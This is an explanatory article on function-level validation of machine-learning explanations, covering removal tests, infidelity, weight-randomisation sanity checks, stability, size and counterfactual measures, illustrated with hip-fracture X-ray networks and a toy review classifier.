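# Function-level validation of AI explanations: testing without annotations or user studies

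## What is function-level validation of an explanation?

Function-level validation, also called functionally-grounded evaluation, uses computation alone to judge explanations of machine-learning models. An explanation is information about why a model produced a particular output. A function-level test scores the explanation without anyone having to use it, rate it or mark the right answer beforehand. The test may alter the model's input and record how the output changes, scramble the model's internal weights, or measure the explanation's size. Researchers need such tests because large neural networks are too complex to read directly, so developers explain them with separate methods, which can be wrong.

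For example, in *Artificial intelligence improves the accuracy of residents*, Sato, Takegami and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to detect fractures on hip X-rays from three Japanese hospitals. It was 96.1% accurate on 1,000 test images. They also added a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks the regions of the image that most influenced the network's output. They drew it with Grad-CAM, a common technique that uses the network's internal signals. The heatmap is meant to show why the network flagged a hip, but how can we tell whether it does this well?

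The obvious way to check an explanation is to look at it. A surgeon on the team checked 20 fracture images, all of which the network had diagnosed correctly, and found that the hottest region was on the fracture site in every one. *Critical evaluation of deep neural networks for wrist fracture detection* reports a similar check of a few wrist images, in which the heatmaps fell on the correct zones. Yet on the harder of that study's two test sets, the wrist network's output did not contribute significantly to predicting fractures once the analysis included the patients' age and sex.

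A viewer cannot tell whether a heatmap is accurate just by seeing which area it highlights. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) describes four cases. If the heatmap highlights the fracture, the network may have used the fracture and the heatmap is accurate, or the network may have used something else and the heatmap is wrong. If it highlights another area, the network may be sound and the heatmap wrong, or the network may be faulty and the heatmap accurate.

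Some networks do use something other than the fracture. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained a network that detected hip fractures with a score of 0.78, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they chose test images so that patients with and without fractures were alike in age, sex, scanner and other circumstances of the visit, the score fell to 0.52, because the network had mostly been recognising those circumstances. Not every network has this fault. Another team's hip-fracture network kept its score of 0.99 under a similar check with fewer variables. A heatmap that accurately showed what Badgeley's network used might well look wrong to a surgeon.

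### Three forms of explanation

A heatmap is one kind of *feature attribution*, an explanation that gives each input feature a number for its importance to the output. The features may be pixels, words or the columns of a table. A *rationale* selects part of the input as the evidence, such as a few words of a review or a boxed region of the X-ray, without scoring the features inside the selection. A *counterfactual explanation* shows a small change to the input that would change the model's decision. In *Explainability Fact Sheets*, Sokol and Flach (2020) give the example of a rejected loan applicant who learns that paying back one current loan would help. For the hip X-ray, the counterfactual could be an edited image with the crack closed, for which the network no longer predicts a fracture.

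### The three levels of evaluation

The usual classification of tests comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They complained that the field relied on "you'll know it when you see it", and they sorted the alternatives into application-grounded, human-grounded and functionally-grounded evaluation, based on who takes part and how real the task is. Molnar, in *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, and Sokol and Flach use the shorter names application level, human level and function level.

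At the application level, the intended users do the real task using the explanation. Doctors make diagnoses with a system built for doctors, and a system that gives pupils homework hints is judged by how the pupils do on a later test. In Molnar's example, radiologists try out fracture-detection software. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept a shortened task as long as the participants are still experts, and they want the system's explanations compared with ones that people produce, which for a fracture might be a colleague's circle around the break.

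In a test of this kind by Sato and colleagues, 31 residents (doctors within two years of finishing medical school) judged 300 of the hip images twice, first unaided and then with the system's heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 84.7% to 91.2%. It is unclear how much of this gain came from the explanation. The unaided attempt always came first, so the residents may have improved partly because they were seeing the images a second time. A heatmap centred on the neck of the femur also reveals that the network has detected a fracture, so they may have followed its diagnosis without using the explanation.

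Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, separated the effect of the explanation from that of the verdict by showing 40 radiographers and 54 students first the plain X-ray, then the heatmap, then the network's verdict. On examinations with a real abnormality, participants' accuracy fell from 65.85% to 57.62% after the heatmap and rose to 72.35% after the verdict. (A table in the same paper gives a smaller fall, from 62.7% to 58.5%.) The network was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations, and many participants worked on their phones, so the result does not show that heatmaps in general reduce accuracy. But it does mean that an improvement in accuracy with the whole system is weak evidence that the explanation helps.

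The human level replaces the experts with lay people and the real task with a simpler one that keeps its essence. This costs less and widens the pool of participants. Volunteers without medical training could choose the better of two heatmaps for the same hip. They could also do *forward simulation*, which means predicting the model's output from an input and an explanation. In this case, they would use the X-ray and the heatmap to predict whether the network will report a fracture. A prediction counts as right when it matches the network's output, even if the network is wrong about the hip. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe a third task, in which participants say how the input would have to change for the model to give a different output.

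Function-level validation uses a computed quantity as a proxy for the quality of an explanation, without human participants. For example, a tester could blank out the region that the fracture heatmap marks and check whether the network's fracture score drops, or measure how much of the image the heatmap covers. Neither test requires a radiologist, a volunteer or a record of where the bone broke.

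Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this third level most appropriate for a class of models, or a measure, that experiments with people have already validated. In one of their two examples, a researcher reports better predictions from a type of model that such experiments have already shown to be interpretable. In the other, a researcher shows that a method gives sparser results than its rivals, meaning that it uses fewer features, provided that someone has already shown sparsity to be desirable.

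They add that function-level tests may also suit methods that are not yet mature and cases where experiments on people would be unethical. For example, a heatmap method that is still being developed does not justify taking up radiologists' time. It would be unethical to give doctors deliberately false heatmaps while they treat patients, just to learn how much harm this does.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

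An explanation can be good in several ways, and a test at any of the three levels may measure one and miss the others. *Faithfulness*, which some authors call correctness or fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. *Plausibility* is how closely it matches what people expect the right reasons to be. *Usefulness* is how much it improves a person's performance on a stated task.

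In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on separating faithfulness from plausibility. Their example is a system with an extra component, trained on justifications written by people, that writes a justification for each decision. The text will sound convincing because it imitates convincing text, but nothing ensures that it reflects how the system reached the decision. They regard an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful as possibly the worst case. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) raises the same concern about large language models that explain their own answers, and suggests that training on human preferences may work against faithful explanations.

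In the fracture case, a heatmap could also be faithful but implausible. If it correctly traced the output of Badgeley's network to signs of the scanner, most doctors would reject it. Their rejection would matter because plausibility seems to influence trust. When Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, showed heatmaps to 12 specialist radiographers, the radiographers disagreed with them on 45.8% of occasions for abnormal examinations, and they trusted the system more where they agreed. But a radiographer's agreement with a heatmap doesn't show whether the heatmap is faithful to the network.

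An explanation can have either of the other two properties without being useful. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, a study of breast imaging, three of the four radiologists valued the heatmap as a check on the algorithm, but on its own it did not significantly raise their diagnostic accuracy. A printout of every weight and operation in the fracture network would be entirely faithful, but a doctor in an emergency department couldn't use it. According to *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), an explanation has value only insofar as it raises the decision-maker's expected performance. The paper also distinguishes the best gain that the available information could allow from the gain that people achieve when they see the explanation, which is usefulness as defined above.

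### Two aims under one name

When Doshi-Velez and Kim described the function level, they had in mind interpretability, which is how readily a person can understand a model or an explanation. They give sparsity as an example of a proxy for interpretability. Molnar's example is the depth of a decision tree, a model that reaches its output through a branching series of questions. If users are known to understand such trees, a shorter tree scores better, provided its predictions are not much worse. Sokol and Flach use depth and width together. Doshi-Velez and Kim already noted that such measures leave it unclear how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few typical examples.

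Many of the tests that researchers have proposed since then target faithfulness instead. Dembinsky and colleagues collected function-level measures from 362 publications and sorted them into 41 groups. Faithfulness is the most common target, with eighteen groups aimed directly at it and three more in part, or just over half of the total. Authors often present both kinds of test together. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the function level in a single sentence with both the size of an explanation and changing the input to check a claim about which features matter. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, likewise lists sparsity next to faithfulness scores.

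The difference matters for the condition about prior validation with people. A size score is in effect a prediction about human readers, so it means little without evidence that they cope better with smaller explanations. A faithfulness score concerns the model. If a heatmap marks the femoral neck as the region the network relied on, that is true or false whatever any radiologist thinks, and no user study could settle it. A faithfulness test does need some technical assurance that its calculation detects faithfulness.

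Testing whether a more faithful explanation is also more helpful requires people. *Position* criticises researchers for optimising faithfulness scores without checking whether they correlate with any practical benefit. *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a visual tool for studying explanations, says that faithfulness is necessary but does not guarantee an explanation that a user can act on.

### Where human annotations belong

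Annotation-based validation, a common method, does not fit neatly into any of the three levels. It compares an explanation with the evidence people marked beforehand as correct. For example, a surgeon draws a rectangle around each fracture, and a program calculates how much the heatmap overlaps with it. For text, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the ERASER benchmark, a collection of language tasks that treats human rationales as the correct answers.

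Some authors classify comparison with human annotations as function-level validation, presumably because no participant is present when the comparison runs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) lists agreement with human annotations as one of four automated, functionally-grounded properties, alongside faithfulness. Dembinsky and colleagues also include annotated datasets, which they group with artificial ones; this is the largest group in their review, with 119 references. Sokol and Flach instead use a comparison between doctors' explanations of X-ray images and an algorithm's as their example of an application-level test, although it measures agreement, where Doshi-Velez and Kim would measure how well the doctors diagnose.

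The narrower usage, in which a function-level test has neither participants nor human-marked answers, seems preferable. Annotation takes people's time, and experts disagree. The 12 radiographers in Rainey's 2024 study reached only fair agreement on whether the six examinations they all read were abnormal, even without comparing exact locations. A more serious problem is that annotations record where a person would look, so a score based on them measures plausibility. A heatmap method that painted the femoral neck on every image, without using the network, would score well against the surgeon's rectangles, while an accurate heatmap of Badgeley's network could score badly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports a similar gap on ERASER, where attribution methods with good function-level scores often fail to pick out the words that annotators marked.

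Experimenters can also create a known correct answer without annotators. The same paper describes a protocol by Bastings and colleagues, who insert particular words into the training texts as shortcuts to the right label, verify that the trained model uses them, and then check whether the explanation ranks those words near the top. The inserted words are called *planted ground truth* because the experimenters put them there and confirmed that the model relies on them. Nobody has to judge what good evidence would look like, so the test stays at the function level.

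## How can a test score an explanation without a person or a label?

An explanation of a model's output implies something about how the model behaves, and a tester can run the model to check. For example, a tester can blank out the region that a hip fracture heatmap highlights and see whether the model's output changes, without any record of whether the hip is broken.

The harder part is deciding what an explanation implies. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that a rationale or a feature attribution can be read as different claims, each of which needs a different test. A rationale could mean that the prediction depends on the selected words, or that those words alone would be enough to produce it. The numbers in a feature attribution could be read as predictions of how far the model's score will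 move when each feature changes, as only a ranking of the features, or as a way to pick out the highest few as a rationale.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published tests in a common form to show where they differ. Each test compares the original input with one or more altered inputs, applies a rule for which model responses support the explanation, and combines the results into one number. The removal tests and infidelity, described below, fit this form. Other tests alter the model instead of the input. Others, such as measures of an explanation's size, do not run the model, so they cannot check a claim about it.

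A very small model makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose that a customer review contains three words that matter, *a*, *b* and *c*, which might be "excellent", "superb" and "prompt". The model predicts that the review is positive, and *s* is its score for that predicted class:

s = 0.5 + 0.3 if *a* or *b* is present + 0.1 if *c* is present

Having both *a* and *b* adds the 0.3 only once. The full review, *x*, contains all three words, so s(x) = 0.9.

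### Removal tests

A deletion test removes features one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and runs the model again after each step. If the ranking is right, the model's score should fall early and steeply. For example, an attribution ranks the words *a*, *b* and *c* in that order, and the score starts at 0.9. The score stays at 0.9 when *a* is removed, falls to 0.6 when *b* is also removed, and falls to 0.5 when *c* is removed too.

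To turn such a curve into a single number, Samek and colleagues average the drops below the original score:

AOPC = [1/(L + 1)] × the sum, from k = 0 to L, of [s(x) − s(x after k removals)]

The letters stand for "area over the perturbation curve", and L is the number of removals. In the review the drops are 0, 0, 0.3 and 0.4, so the result is 0.175. Dembinsky and colleagues observe that few measures of explanation quality have a clear threshold for what counts as good, so testers compare the result with the result for a random order, which averages 0.15 for this review, or for a trivial explanation, such as the outlines in an image.

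An insertion test instead starts from an empty or blurred input and restores the features, most important first. A good explanation makes the score climb quickly. With the same ranking, the score of the review goes from 0.5 to 0.8, stays at 0.8, and ends at 0.9. Restoring the most important features first passes through the same inputs as deleting the least important first, as long as both tests use the same *removal rule*, the choice of what replaces a missing feature. (Samek and colleagues fill squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random values.) So insertion shows whether the highly ranked features are enough to support the prediction, while deletion shows whether the prediction needs them.

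DeYoung and colleagues apply the same two ideas to rationales in the ERASER benchmark, with two measures that do not use its human annotations. For a rationale R:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

A good rationale should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the evidence should hurt the prediction, and low sufficiency, because the evidence alone should nearly restore it. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, since a low score means that the rationale is sufficient. When the explanation is a feature attribution, a tester must first choose how many of the top-ranked features to include in the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

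For the rationale {*a*}, the model scores 0.8 with *a* alone, so sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, which is good. Without *a*, the review still contains *b* and *c* and the model still scores 0.9, so comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, as one would expect for a word the model ignores.

The redundant word *b* causes this. The model adds 0.3 if it finds either word, so the score includes the 0.3 both when the tester deletes only *a* and when the tester keeps only *a*. Both results describe the model correctly, and the prediction does not depend on *a* when *b* is present. But it would be wrong to conclude that *a* plays no part in how the model works, because the formula treats *a* and *b* alike, and deleting both lowers the score to 0.6. Dembinsky and colleagues also warn that removing a feature may leave the output unchanged if the input contains a redundant one. This is unlikely to be rare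 in practice, since people who like a product tend to praise it more than once.

In tables of numbers, an empty income field may not be a meaningful input, so Agarwal and colleagues change features by small random amounts instead of removing them. Their *prediction gap on important features* is the average size of the change in the output when the tester changes the highest-ranked features. A good explanation should have a large gap for these features and a small gap for the others. Both measures count changes in either direction, whereas a deletion test counts a rise in the score against the explanation.

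All of these tests measure faithfulness in the limited sense that they check a statement about the model against what the model does. They use only the ranking of the features or the selection of a few features. An attribution that gave *a* a weight of 50 and *b* a weight of 49 would get the same deletion curve as one that gave them 0.2 and 0.1.

### Infidelity

Yeh and colleagues proposed a measure that takes the numbers seriously. They treat an attribution as a forecast of how much the score will fall when the input changes in some way, and they measure how far off the forecast is:

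infidelity = the expected value of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here φ is the attribution and I is a *perturbation*, the amount that the tester subtracts from each feature. The tester draws a perturbation at random and forecasts the fall in the model's output as φ·I, the sum of each feature's attribution times the change in that feature. The tester then runs the model on the original and altered inputs and takes the difference, which is the actual fall. The infidelity is the squared gap between the forecast and the actual fall, averaged over many perturbations, and a perfect score is zero.

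Each word in the review counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The simplest perturbation removes one word, chosen uniformly at random. The attribution (0.15, 0.15, 0.1) splits the credit for the shared 0.3 equally between *a* and *b*. For the removal of either *a* or *b*, the predicted drop is 0.15 but the score does not change, so the squared error is 0.0225. For *c*, the prediction is exactly right, so the error is 0. The infidelity is the average squared error, (0.0225 + 0.0225 + 0)/3 = 0.015.

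The attribution (0, 0, 0.1) does better. Its infidelity is exactly 0, because it correctly predicts that removing *a* or *b* alone has no effect. Yet it assigns zero to both words, which together supply most of the model's score. If the tester removed both, the attribution would predict no change, but the model's score would fall by 0.3. An infidelity of 0 only means that the attribution was accurate for the perturbations the tester tried.

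No attribution could predict all of these cases correctly. To predict the single removals, the numbers for *a* and *b* must both be 0, but to predict the joint removal, they must add up to 0.3. An attribution adds up separate contributions, and the "or" in the model can't be split into them. So high infidelity can come from the form of the explanation as well as from a bad method for computing it.

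In one variant, Bhatt and colleagues pick random sets of features of a fixed size and calculate the correlation between the sum of the attributions in each set and the fall in the score. Correlation ignores scale, so doubling every attribution leaves the result the same, although it would change the infidelity. Completeness is a stricter test, which Dembinsky and colleagues place in the same group. It requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the score of the input and the score of a blank one. For the review, this difference is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The attribution (0.15, 0.15, 0.1) meets the requirement, while (0, 0, 0.1), which had perfect infidelity, falls short by 0.3.

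### Scrambling the model

An edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture, would draw a neat hip bone on every X-ray. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) relays the concern that such output would look coherent but be unrelated to the network's decision.

Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a way to catch such methods. (A saliency map is a heatmap of this kind.) A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so an explanation that helps someone find faults in the network should change when the weights do. Their example is a model with two inputs, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. An explanation based on the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as each input changes, is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂), so it changes whenever they do.

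In a large network, the tester replaces the trained weights with random ones and computes the heatmap again for the same image. The tester can randomise all the weights at once, in a cascade from the last layer towards the input, or in only a single layer. The tester then measures how similar the two heatmaps are, for example by correlating their pixel rankings, and low similarity is the good result. In a companion test, the tester trains a second model on the same images with shuffled labels. That model has nothing meaningful to learn, so its explanations should differ from those of the properly trained one.

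The well-known methods Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed this test. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, reports that Adebayo and colleagues observed that the maps from both methods did not depend on the model's weights or training data. Guided Backpropagation traces the output back through the network to the pixels, discarding negative signals. Guided Grad-CAM combines the result with a Grad-CAM heatmap, the kind that Sato's team drew on their hip X-rays. The review adds that both methods had performed very well on the other measures it covers, so this test is worth running even when an explanation has already passed another one.

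*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later compared the maps from eight methods. All the methods that leave the gradients unmodified on the way back through the network passed the test, because their maps responded to the scrambling. One of these is Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. On an image network called Inception, the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients maps before and after scrambling fell close to zero as soon as the last layer had random weights, and stayed there as the cascade continued.

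*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenged the result for Guided Backpropagation, finding that the outcome of the test depends on the images and the task. The study used composite images that contain more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one model to name the digit and another to name the shape. The design determines which object decides the label, so this is a form of planted ground truth. On these images, both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient passed. Their maps highlighted the object that mattered and looked different from the maps of a random model. The study concludes that the test gives no reason to prefer one method over the other. Guided Backpropagation may have failed earlier because an ordinary photograph often has a single object in the middle, and a map of almost any network will highlight that object, whether or not the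 network has learned anything.

*Investigating sanity checks* suggests that random weights make the network's output vary less smoothly with its input, which adds noise to the gradients. A map may also change partly because it has become noisier, and that change would be weak evidence of what the original map revealed. To make the comparison more stable, Hedström and colleagues average the results over several slightly altered copies of each input.

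Even a clear pass does not prove that an explanation is faithful. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* ran the cascade on a new image model designed to be easier to interpret, found low similarity between the maps, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. But a program that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would also draw a completely different map each time the weights changed, and it would explain nothing. The test can expose an explanation method that ignores the model, but it cannot show that a method which responds to the model describes it correctly. It therefore checks a necessary condition for faithfulness and does not measure how faithful an explanation is.

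The same comparison can also test a score. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that re-expresses the internal signals of a language model as many features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for something a person can name. To check this by computation, they typically have another language model read texts that activate a feature and describe it, then measure how well the description predicts where else the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tried such measures on transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and found that they did not distinguish those with trained weights from those with random weights.

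A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, so a good score on such a measure cannot by itself show that the features reflect what the model learned in training. This doesn't mean the features are meaningless. A random transformer still receives real text, and its internal signals still differ from word to word, so a feature that responds to a particular word might be easy to describe whether or not the model has been trained. Here the test counts against the measure meant to judge explanation methods, whereas in 2018 it counted against some of the methods themselves.

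### Stability under small changes

If two X-rays of the same hip differ only by a little noise, a doctor would expect the same diagnosis and the same heatmap. Stability tests measure whether the second expectation holds. The tester makes small changes to the input, computes a new explanation for each altered version, and compares it with the original. A common formula, from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, takes the worst case among the inputs x′ near x:

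instability = the largest value of (distance between the explanations of x and x′) / (distance between x and x′)

A low value is good. Some versions only count altered inputs for which the model's prediction stays the same. Others search for the most damaging change. The tester records how often an attacker succeeds, where the attacker may try to change the explanation without changing the prediction, or to change the prediction without changing the explanation.

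An explanation that changes for no reason cannot be describing the model well, but a stability test can also penalize changes that are correct. In the three-word review, removing *a* has no effect while *b* is present. Deleting *b* leaves the model's score at 0.9, but removing *a* then lowers the score by 0.3, because there is no longer a second word to take its place. An attribution that correctly reports the effect of removing each word must therefore raise its number for *a* from 0 to 0.3, although only one word has changed and the prediction has stayed the same. A stability test would count this against the attribution, yet it would give a perfect score to an explanation that assigned the same fixed numbers to every review.

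Agarwal and colleagues deal with part of this problem by dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the model's internal signals, which allows the explanation to change when the model's processing does. Kindermans and colleagues remove the problem altogether by shifting all the inputs by a fixed amount and adjusting the network's first layer to cancel the shift, so that everything after that point, including the output, stays the same. If the explanation still changes, the model's later processing cannot be the cause. Dembinsky and colleagues group this test with the randomisation tests and count it as a measure of faithfulness. They treat ordinary stability as a separate technical property, which they connect with users' trust. That seems right, since a stability score alone does not show whether the explanation was correct.

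### Size

Size measures use only the explanation. For a feature attribution, the simplest counts the features whose numbers are nonzero or above some threshold. The count treats a large number and a tiny one alike, so some researchers prefer entropy, which measures how evenly the importance is spread. If all of it falls on one word, the entropy is 0. For the attribution (0.15, 0.15, 0.1), the entropy is 1.56 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three words, so the importance is spread almost evenly.

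The way to measure an explanation's size depends on its form. For a decision tree, it can be the depth or the number of nodes or leaves. For a set of rules, it can be the number of rules and of conditions in each rule, and for a written explanation, the number of words. Samek and colleagues use the explanation's compressed file size, which works for nearly any form because a file with little information in it compresses well. For heatmaps, the position of the highlighted pixels can matter as well as their number. Fong and Vedaldi measure the area of the smallest box that contains all the highlighted pixels, which is small when the pixels are close together and large when they are scattered.

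A smaller value counts as better on all of these measures, on the assumption that brevity helps readers, but none of them tests faithfulness. A heatmap that highlights one randomly chosen pixel would score very well, and an empty explanation would get the best possible score. Researchers therefore report size alongside a measure of faithfulness, and improving one can worsen the other. For example, the rationale {*a*} is shorter than {*a*, *b*}, but it leaves out half of what the model would respond to.

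### Measures for counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation is easier to check than a heatmap because it specifies a change that should alter the model's decision. The tester can make that change and run the model. If the decision changes as specified, the counterfactual has *validity*. Suppose the model in the example labels a review positive only when *s* is at least 0.7. Deleting *a* leaves the score at 0.9, so that counterfactual is invalid. Deleting both *a* and *b* gives 0.6, so that one is valid. A removal test on *a* alone did not show that the pair matters, but a valid counterfactual that only deletes words must delete both, because no smaller deletion changes the label.

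Methods for producing counterfactuals do not always find a valid one. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) ran one established method on three datasets. It succeeded for 755 of 1,625 mushrooms that a model had classified as edible or poisonous (46%), 211 of 423 people in an obesity dataset (50%), and 25 of 60 heart patients (42%). Anyone comparing methods needs this success rate, because other measures usually describe only the counterfactuals that worked. A method could score well on those measures by finding very small changes for a few easy cases and failing on the rest.

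Validity alone is a low bar, since a completely different review would also change the label. The other measures are meant to pick out counterfactuals that a person could use, and Liedeker and colleagues give standard formulas for them. For an original input x and a counterfactual x′:

sparsity = the number of features for which x and x′ differ

proximity = the sum of the sizes of those differences

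closeness = the average distance from x′ to its k nearest neighbours in the training data

Lower values are better for all three measures, despite their names. In the review, deleting *a* and *b* has a sparsity and a proximity of 2, because each word goes from 1 to 0. The two measures can differ when features have more than two values. A loan applicant could change the decision by earning far more, which changes one feature by a large amount, or by making small changes to five features. The five small changes may have better proximity but worse sparsity. Proximity also depends on units. If income is in pounds, a raise of £500 counts as 500 and paying off one loan counts as 1, so testers first convert the features to a common scale. Liedeker and colleagues use the range from −1 to 1 for numerical features.

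Closeness is the average distance from a counterfactual to real training examples, and a low value is supposed to rule out changes that are small but unrealistic. For the hip X-ray, closing the crack in the image might flip the network's prediction, but so might adding a faint pattern of noise that no scanner would produce. The noise could easily have the better proximity, yet it would tell a doctor nothing useful about hips, even though it reveals something true about the network. Some researchers also restrict which features may change, so that a counterfactual does not lower a loan applicant's age.

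Liedeker and colleagues compute several other measures, two of which use a second model or a second explanation. The *oracle score* multiplies the probability that the original model gives the new class by the probability that a separately trained model gives it, so the score is high only when both probabilities are high. *Completeness* (different from the quantity of the same name above) measures how much of the importance in a feature attribution belongs to the features that the counterfactual changed. It uses only the five most important features from SHAP, a widely used attribution method. Completeness therefore tests one explanation against another, and Kumar and colleagues, cited by Dembinsky and colleagues, caution that such comparisons can pass on biases that the two methods share.

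Of the measures in this family, only validity directly checks the counterfactual's claim about the model. Sparsity, proximity and closeness measure features that people are assumed to want. Another weakness of these three is that many methods use them as targets, a problem that size measures for heatmaps share to a lesser degree. For example, a program that searches for the nearest valid counterfactual will score well on proximity. Dembinsky and colleagues see a risk of circularity, since a measure may no longer be a reliable way to judge a method built to optimise it.

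### How the published measures are spread

Research has covered these families unevenly. The table shows how many of the 362 publications reviewed by Dembinsky and colleagues belong to each relevant group, and which property the reviewers assign to that group. They call the last two properties parsimony and plausibility.

| Test | Publications | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Removal guided by the explanation | 75 | Faithfulness |
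| Infidelity and related measures | 10 | Faithfulness |
| Randomised weights | 5 | Faithfulness |
| Randomised labels | 2 | Faithfulness |
| Validity of counterfactuals | 18 | Faithfulness |
| Stability under small changes | 19 | Stability |
| Resistance to deliberate attacks on the input | 10 | Stability |
| Size of the explanation | 51 | Brevity |
| Proximity and sparsity of counterfactuals | 25 | Brevity and plausibility |
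| Closeness of counterfactuals to the data | 11 | Plausibility |

The reviewers included a paper only if it proposed a measure or a new variant of one, so the figures show where researchers have developed new tests, not how often they use each one. The randomisation test, for example, accounts for only five of the publications, although other researchers have run it on new models and argued over its results. A large number of variants may even be a sign of trouble, because there are many ways to remove a feature, order the removals and add up the changes, and the field has not settled on one.

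Only seven of the 41 groups involve running the model on altered inputs, which may be the most familiar approach. Another six alter the model, and two need specially prepared data or models. The remaining 26 leave both the input and the model unchanged. Of these, 13 use only the explanation and the input, and the other 13 also use the model's outputs or internal signals. Almost all measures of brevity and plausibility are among these 26, while measures of faithfulness appear in every category.

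The number of publications per group also varies widely. The average is 13.4, but the median is only 5, and eight groups have just one. Dembinsky and colleagues found 25 groups of measures that apply to feature attributions. They found only two that had already been used for explanations written in ordinary language, although they think another 15 could be adapted.

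## Why do these tests run on any model, and where does that stop?

To compute comprehensiveness, a tester needs only an input, a rationale and a model that returns a score. The input can be an X-ray, a loan application or a review, and no expert has to say what the right reason is. The same is true of deletion curves, infidelity and most of the other tests, because their formulas use only inputs, outputs and explanations.

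For this reason, Dembinsky and colleagues do not sort their 41 groups of measures by type of model or data. They found that, with a few exceptions, the measures work on any model and on tables, images and graphs. They think the measures could also be adapted to models that generate content. For example, a measure based on accuracy could instead use the probability that the model assigns to a text.

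Researchers move tests between fields. *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021) applied remove-and-retrain, a test common for image networks and described below, to recordings of brain activity from autistic and typically developing participants. It compared each explanation method with random removal, a comparison that can also be made with photographs.

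However, running the same test on two models does not make the results comparable. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) warns that measures based on a model's raw scores work for comparing explanations of one fixed model but become unreliable across models, because their scales and decision boundaries differ. If one model's scores run from −2 to 2 and another's from −50 to 50, equally good explanations will produce very different drops in score.

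### The access each test needs

Dembinsky and colleagues sort the measures into five levels of *contextuality*, which is how far each measure depends on the model and the data, or intervenes in them. The table splits the fourth level into two rows because overwriting a model's weights takes far less work than retraining it. The last column is for someone who pays a company per query and sees only the model's answers.

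| Level | What the tester needs | Examples | Possible with paid queries alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The explanation and the input | Size; sparsity and proximity of counterfactuals | Yes |
| 2 | The model's outputs or internal signals | Validity of counterfactuals | Yes, where outputs are enough |
| 3 | Outputs or explanations for altered inputs | Removal tests; infidelity; stability | Often |
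| 4 | The weights | Randomised weights | No |
| 4 | The training data and new training runs | Shuffled labels; remove-and-retrain | No |
| 5 | Specially prepared data or models | Planted ground truth | Not usually |

At the third level, which tests a customer can run depends on what the service returns. Comprehensiveness and infidelity need a score. If the customer gets only a label, they can still check whether a counterfactual is valid, or count how many words they must delete before the label changes. The tests can also take many queries. Deleting the words of a 200-word review one at a time takes 201 queries, including one for the full review, and comparing the result with 20 random orders takes almost 4,000 more.

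Stability tests also need a new explanation for every altered input. SHAP can produce one from queries, because it runs the model on inputs with features missing, but a gradient map requires the weights. Even at the first level, closeness is an exception, because it compares a counterfactual with the training data, which a paying customer rarely has.

Dembinsky and colleagues add that only the first three levels give information about explanations in use. Measures at the last two levels judge explanation methods under modified conditions. Scrambling a network's weights may therefore give a hospital reason to distrust a heatmap method, but it cannot show whether the heatmap for one patient is accurate.

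### What replaces a missing feature

Removal tests require the score of "x without R", but the formula doesn't specify what that input looks like, so the tester has to choose a removal rule. The options depend on the kind of data.

An image network expects a value for every pixel, so the tester can't leave any out. They can paint the region black, fill it with the average colour, blur it, or use an *inpainting* model to fill it with plausible content. None of these is neutral. Air looks black on an X-ray, so a black square over the hip might itself affect the network. An inpainting model might draw healthy bone or another crack.

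A tester can delete a word from a text, but the remaining text may be ungrammatical, and deleting "not" reverses a sentence's meaning. The tester can instead replace the word with a mask token (a placeholder) or set to zero its *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. In a table, the tester might replace an applicant's income with the average, but this could create an unemployed applicant with an average salary.

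*Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) compares six rules from earlier work for changing values in measurements over time. The tester can replace a value with zero, with the average of the stretch leading up to it, with noise that has the same mean and spread as the series, or with a random value from the series' range. The tester can also flip the value's sign or subtract it from the maximum. Zero was a moderate choice in this study because the datasets were scaled to have an average of zero, but it would be absurd for a patient's temperature in degrees Celsius.

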